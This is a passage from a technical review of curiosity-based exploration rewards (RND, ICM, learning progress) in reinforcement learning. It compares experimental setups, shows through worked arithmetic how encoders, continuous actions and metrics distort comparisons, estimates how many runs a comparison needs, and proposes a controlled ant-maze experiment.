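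The agent in these tasks needed to get unstuck, and more random actions can be enough for that. RND has a larger advantage where random actions make no progress, as in the long ant mazes, though it was not enough on its own there. Farrahi and Mahmood did not use RND in their one test on a physical arm. The combination that had worked best in simulation failed in that test, and only the version without the extra normalisation learned the task. A single run of each is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that RND's results in simulation would carry over to a physical robot.

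### Curiosity about a humanoid's feet

RND has also served a much narrower purpose in training a humanoid robot to walk. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) describes a simulated teacher policy that hardly lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling, even though the designers had included a reward for raising the swinging foot. They added RND to make the policy try other steps.

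RND receives a chosen "curiosity state" instead of the robot's full observation. This state contains the positions of the two feet relative to the body and a scan of the ground's height, so an unfamiliar combination of foot position and terrain earns a bonus, but an odd arm movement does not. The bonus has a hand-set weight of 2.0, and the networks are small, with 16 outputs each.

People therefore made most of the decisions about what was interesting. This avoids the problem of irrelevant details in images, and it suits a task where the designers know which behaviour is missing. The designers report that the feet stayed low without RND but give no measured comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The robot also received a detailed set of task rewards throughout training, in addition to the bonus.

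## Why results from pixels and continuous actions are hard to compare

Tests of these intrinsic rewards differ in much more than the reward. The table lists the settings of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Input | Actions | Base agent | Budget | Seeds | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, ICM in Doom | pixels | discrete | A3C | until convergence | 3 | reaching the vest |
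| Burda and colleagues, curiosity plus score in five Atari games | pixels | discrete | PPO | 100 million frames | 3 | average score |
| Burda and colleagues, RND in Atari games | pixels | discrete | PPO | 1.97 billion frames in most runs | 3–10 | average score, rooms found |
| Taïga and colleagues, Atari games | pixels | discrete | Rainbow | 200 million frames | 5 | average score |
| Yuan and colleagues, Super Mario | pixels | discrete | PPO | 10 million steps | 5 | score, not used in training |
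| Raileanu and Rocktäschel, MiniGrid | partial view of a grid | discrete | IMPALA | over 100 million frames in the hardest maze | 5 | reaching the goal |
| Gaven and colleagues, learning progress over goals | text | discrete | language model | 500,000 episodes | 8 | success rate |
| Laskin and colleagues, URLB from state | state variables | continuous | DDPG | 2 million steps, then 100,000 | 10 | later task return |
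| Laskin and colleagues, URLB from pixels | pixels | continuous | DrQ-v2 | 2 million steps, then 100,000 | 10 | later task return |
| Radji and Maillard, control, mazes and small games | mostly state variables | both | PPO | 1 million steps | 32 | task return |

No two teams in the table used the same combination of task, agent and budget, so a difference between their results can come from any of these. The units also differ. In the RND experiments, 1.97 billion frames correspond to about 492 million choices of action, because each choice lasts four frames, while Radji and Maillard's agents made one million choices. The only row for learning progress concerns goals written in English, so the three kinds of reward have no task in common.

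The two URLB rows differ in more than whether the agents received pixels or state variables. Laskin and colleagues had the agents hold each action for two simulator steps with pixels and one with state variables. The agents also trained on batches of 256 stored steps with pixels and 1,024 with state variables. If the budget counts simulator steps, the agents with pixels chose half as many actions.

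### Pixels and the encoder

When a forward model predicts pixels, the reward depends on how many pixels it gets wrong. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an image has 84 by 84 pixels. The camera turns, and the model is off by 0.2 in half the pixels, which gives a squared error of 141. A key that the agent has never seen covers 8 by 8 pixels, and the model is off by 0.8 in each, which gives a squared error of 41. The agent's reward for turning the camera is more than three times its reward for finding the key. When pixel prediction did badly in their games, Burda and colleagues similarly suspected that small irrelevant details dominated the error.

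An encoder changes how much each kind of error counts. Suppose one feature represents the camera angle and another represents the objects in view. If the model's prediction of the camera angle is off by 3 units after a turn, and its prediction of the objects is off by 1 unit when a key appears, the squared errors are 9 and 1. With an encoder that scales the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 2, they become 0.09 and 4. The agent now prefers the key, even though the reward formula is the same. A comparison of ICM with RND is therefore also a comparison of inverse features with random ones, unless the experimenters give both methods the same features.

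A learned encoder also changes the reward while the policy is learning from it. Suppose the forward model correctly predicts a familiar room's features as (1, 0). Further training then rotates the feature space by 10 degrees, so the room's features become (0.98, 0.17). The room hasn't changed, but the squared prediction error rises from 0 to 0.03, and a 30-degree rotation would raise it to 0.27. The inverse loss doesn't prevent this, because the inverse model's next layer can undo any rotation.

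Burda and colleagues used batch normalisation in their maze experiments and in the tests on new Super Mario levels. This method gives every feature a standard mean and spread within each batch, which stabilises the scale of the features but does not stop them from rotating. An encoder that learned more slowly would drift less. But when Yuan and colleagues trained the networks that compute the reward on less data, both ICM's encoder and its forward model learned more slowly, so the resulting drop in performance doesn't show whether a steadier encoder would help.

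Pixels also make the policy harder to learn. Laskin and colleagues tested state variables separately because these give the agent a nearly ideal description of its situation, so it only has to learn behaviour. Their framework allows the reward and the policy to share an encoder, so a method can score higher from pixels by training better features for the policy, even if it explores no better.

Distracting backgrounds make the choice of encoder matter more. When Lamb and colleagues played a video behind a robot arm, inverse features captured the arm's position much better than an autoencoder's features did. A reward based on the autoencoder's features would probably have tracked the video, but the evidence is indirect, because Lamb and colleagues measured what the features contained and did not train a curious agent on them. In the maze of Joseph and colleagues, where the ant's own actions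 changed the walls, inverse features did not keep ICM from being distracted, while disagreement still led to some exploration. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on whether the agent controls the background.

### Continuous actions

In URLB, ICM's inverse model has to estimate torques instead of choosing among a few actions. Often several torques produce nearly the same change. For example, if an arm rests against the end stop of a joint, any torque between 0.5 and 1 keeps it there. The best estimate is 0.75, which is typically off by about 0.14 no matter how good the features are.

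A model that infers actions from images by minimising squared error can predict an action the agent never takes. Suppose the agent applies torques of −1 and 1 equally often to a limb outside the camera's view, so the image stays the same. The model then predicts 0, whereas a classifier could correctly give each torque a probability of 50%. Dividing each joint's torque range into bins lets a classifier handle continuous actions. For an ant with eight joints and five bins per joint, it needs only 40 outputs if it treats the joints as independent.

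Predicting torques instead of discrete actions also changes the balance between ICM's two losses. With four equally frequent actions, an inverse model that assigns them equal probabilities has a loss of 1.39. With torques spread evenly between −1 and 1, a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.33 per joint. For the ant, which has eight joints, the inverse loss is then 0.33 if the program averages the errors and 2.67 if it adds them up. The weight β = 0.2 that Pathak and colleagues used in Doom therefore has a different effect in each case.

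This matters most if the forward loss also trains the encoder. With averaging, features that reveal every action lower the combined loss by 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27. Once the forward loss exceeds 0.27/0.2, or about 1.3, the combined loss is lower if the encoder maps every observation to the same features. In the Doom example, this limit was about 5.

Small time steps are a further difficulty. Suppose a limb at rest accelerates at 5 radians per second squared. After 0.02 seconds, it has turned by

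½ × 5 × 0.02² = 0.001 radians

If the limb is 20 pixels long in the image, its tip has moved 0.02 pixels after 0.02 seconds, which no inverse model could detect. After 0.2 seconds, the tip has moved 2 pixels. Holding an action twice as long makes the displacement four times as large, so whether inverse features work at all can depend on how many times each action is repeated. The problem is smaller with state variables because they include the limb's velocity, which has already changed by 0.1 radians per second after 0.02 seconds.

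When consecutive observations are almost identical, a forward model can also do well by predicting that nothing changes. Its error is the distance between the two observations, which grows with speed. A limb that swings ten times as fast produces a squared error 100 times as large. Until the model learns to predict the movement better, the agent gets the most reward by thrashing. Learning progress would reward thrashing only while the model was getting better at predicting it.

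Implementation details can hide or limit this effect. In URLB, Laskin and colleagues replaced ICM's reward r with log(1 + r), so an error of 100 gives only 6.7 times the reward of an error of 1. They list no such change for RND or disagreement. RND may reward violent movement for another reason, since extreme joint velocities are unlike the data its predictor has trained on. But Laskin and colleagues clipped RND's normalised inputs at 5, so velocities 6 and 20 standard deviations above the mean become the same input.

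Novel behaviour can also be useless without being violent. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the methods in URLB that learn a set of distinct skills often learn different ways of lying on the ground. Older control tasks hide this problem because they end the episode when the robot falls, so the agent can learn mostly upright behaviour.

### What to measure

An exploration bonus adds little in walking tasks that reward the agent at every step, because the agent can improve through small random changes. Radji and Maillard made the rewards in walking tasks sparser by giving a reward of 1 for each whole unit of distance from the start and nothing in between. Their program records the farthest mark reached, so the agent cannot collect the same reward twice by stepping back and forth across a mark. The first mark is only one unit away, though, so these tasks are much easier to explore than a maze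 with a single distant goal.

Researchers can measure exploration directly, but the usual measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a maze has 100 cells. Agent A visits all of them but spends 90.1% of its time in one cell and 0.1% in each of the others. Agent B divides its time equally among 50 cells. Agent A scores higher on coverage, the share of cells visited, but lower on entropy, which measures how widely and evenly an agent spreads its time.

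| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Entropy, as a number of equally visited cells | 2.2 | 50 |
| Has found a goal in a cell that B never visits | yes | no |

Agent A is better by coverage and agent B by entropy. Which one learns a later task faster depends on the task. If the goal is in one of B's cells, B has far more experience near it. Measures also diverge in real experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, letting RND's intrinsic return continue past "game over" increased the number of rooms found but hardly changed the average score.

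Coverage also depends on which variables the researchers count. Dividing each of an ant's eight joint angles into ten bins gives 100 million cells, and an agent can visit at most 2% of them in two million steps. An ant that thrashes on the spot could score well on this measure. Counting only its position on the floor would reward walking, but someone has to decide that position is what matters. Laskin and colleagues considered it hard to find a general measure of how varied an agent's data are, which is one reason they chose return on later tasks for URLB.

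Results also depend on which score from a training run is reported. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared the score at the end of training with the highest score during training. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps each, this choice changed the results by more than the actual difference between two algorithms. One algorithm had appeared better than another only because its inventors had reported its highest score.

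### How many runs a comparison needs

The interval of about 9% to 99% for ICM's success rate p in the hardest Doom setting, after two successes in three runs, comes from two equations. At the lower limit, two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.094

At the upper limit, two or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.992

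With 20 successes in 30 runs, the interval would be 47% to 83%. Even three successes in three runs would give an interval of 29% to 100%.

Three runs per method are also too few to compare two methods at the usual 5% level. Even if one method succeeds every time and the other never does, the difference is not significant. If the methods were equally good, three successes in six runs would all belong to the same method one time in ten. With five runs of each method, the corresponding figure is below 1%. Smaller differences need far more runs, about 32 of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 67% and 33%.

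Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs are usual in deep reinforcement learning. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games and drew smaller samples from the results. Reliable medians across the games required closer to 50 or 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers consider enough. That many runs are often impractical, since even five runs on each of 50 Atari games at the standard length take more than 1,000 days on one graphics card.

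They therefore recommend getting more information from few runs:

- **Stratified bootstrap intervals:** a program draws runs at random from each game's results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval.
- **Interquartile mean:** the average of the middle half of all scores, which a few extreme results cannot dominate.
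- **Performance profiles:** a graph of the share of runs that score above each possible threshold.

These tools need care in tests of exploration, where runs often either find the reward or get nothing. If all three runs of a method succeed on a single task, every bootstrap sample also has a success rate of 100%, so the interval has zero width. Agarwal and colleagues warn that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow in general. The interquartile mean can hide rare successes. If two of eight runs on one task find the reward, the interquartile mean discards both successes and two of the failures, leaving a mean of zero. A performance profile would still show that a quarter of the runs succeeded.

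More runs do not correct for unequal tuning. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend two stages in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers first run each of a set of settings several times, and widen the range if the best value lies at its edge. They then run the chosen setting again with new seeds and report only those results, so that lucky runs from the first stage do not count.

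Patterson and colleagues also separate demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from studies that explain why it works. RND's results in Montezuma's Revenge are a convincing demonstration, but finding out how much of a result comes from the reward takes a different kind of experiment.

### A test that isolates the reward

A simulated ant in a large maze would suit such an experiment. The simulator can produce both camera images and state variables at each moment, so the policy could always receive state variables while only the input to the exploration reward changed. The results then could not depend on how well the policy interprets images. Episodes would have a fixed length, each action would last the same amount of time in every condition, and the only extrinsic reward would be at a distant goal.

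The experimenters would vary four things independently:

- **Reward:** forward-model error, RND error, or learning progress measured against a slowly updated copy of the forward model.
- **Feature space of the reward:** state variables, features of a fixed random network that sees the images, or features that an inverse model learns from the images during exploration.
- **Base agent:** PPO, or an agent with a world model such as DreamerV3.
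- **Actions:** continuous, or five bins per joint.

Combining forward-model error with inverse features gives ICM. RND could also use inverse features if its target were a small random network that took them as input. Two control agents need no feature space. One gets no bonus, and if it succeeds, the task is too easy to test exploration. The other gets a count-based bonus for its true position in the maze. If it fails, recognising new places is not enough for that agent, and the other bonuses have little chance of helping it.

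Suppose an agent rewarded for forward-model error covers 40% of the maze with random features and 60% with inverse features, while an agent rewarded with RND covers 50% with both. Then neither reward is better in general, because their ranking depends on the features. If the ranking stayed the same across feature spaces, agents and action types, that would be good evidence that the reward itself made the difference.

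Every combination would get the same number of trial settings, including several bonus weights, on mazes left out of the final test. The main measure, chosen in advance, would be the share of runs that reach the goal. Also recording coverage, entropy and average joint speed would show whether a high intrinsic reward came from travelling through the maze or from thrashing.

The three rewards with three feature spaces, plus the two controls, make 11 conditions, or 44 with both agents and both kinds of action. Testing 12 settings with five runs each, then running the best one 30 more times, would take 3,960 runs across all 44. Repeating the final runs for PPO with continuous actions, once with moving pictures on the walls and once with pictures that the ant's actions change, would add 660. The experiment would be large but feasible, since Laskin and colleagues needed roughly 8,000 runs for URLB,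 each lasting between 30 minutes and 12 hours.
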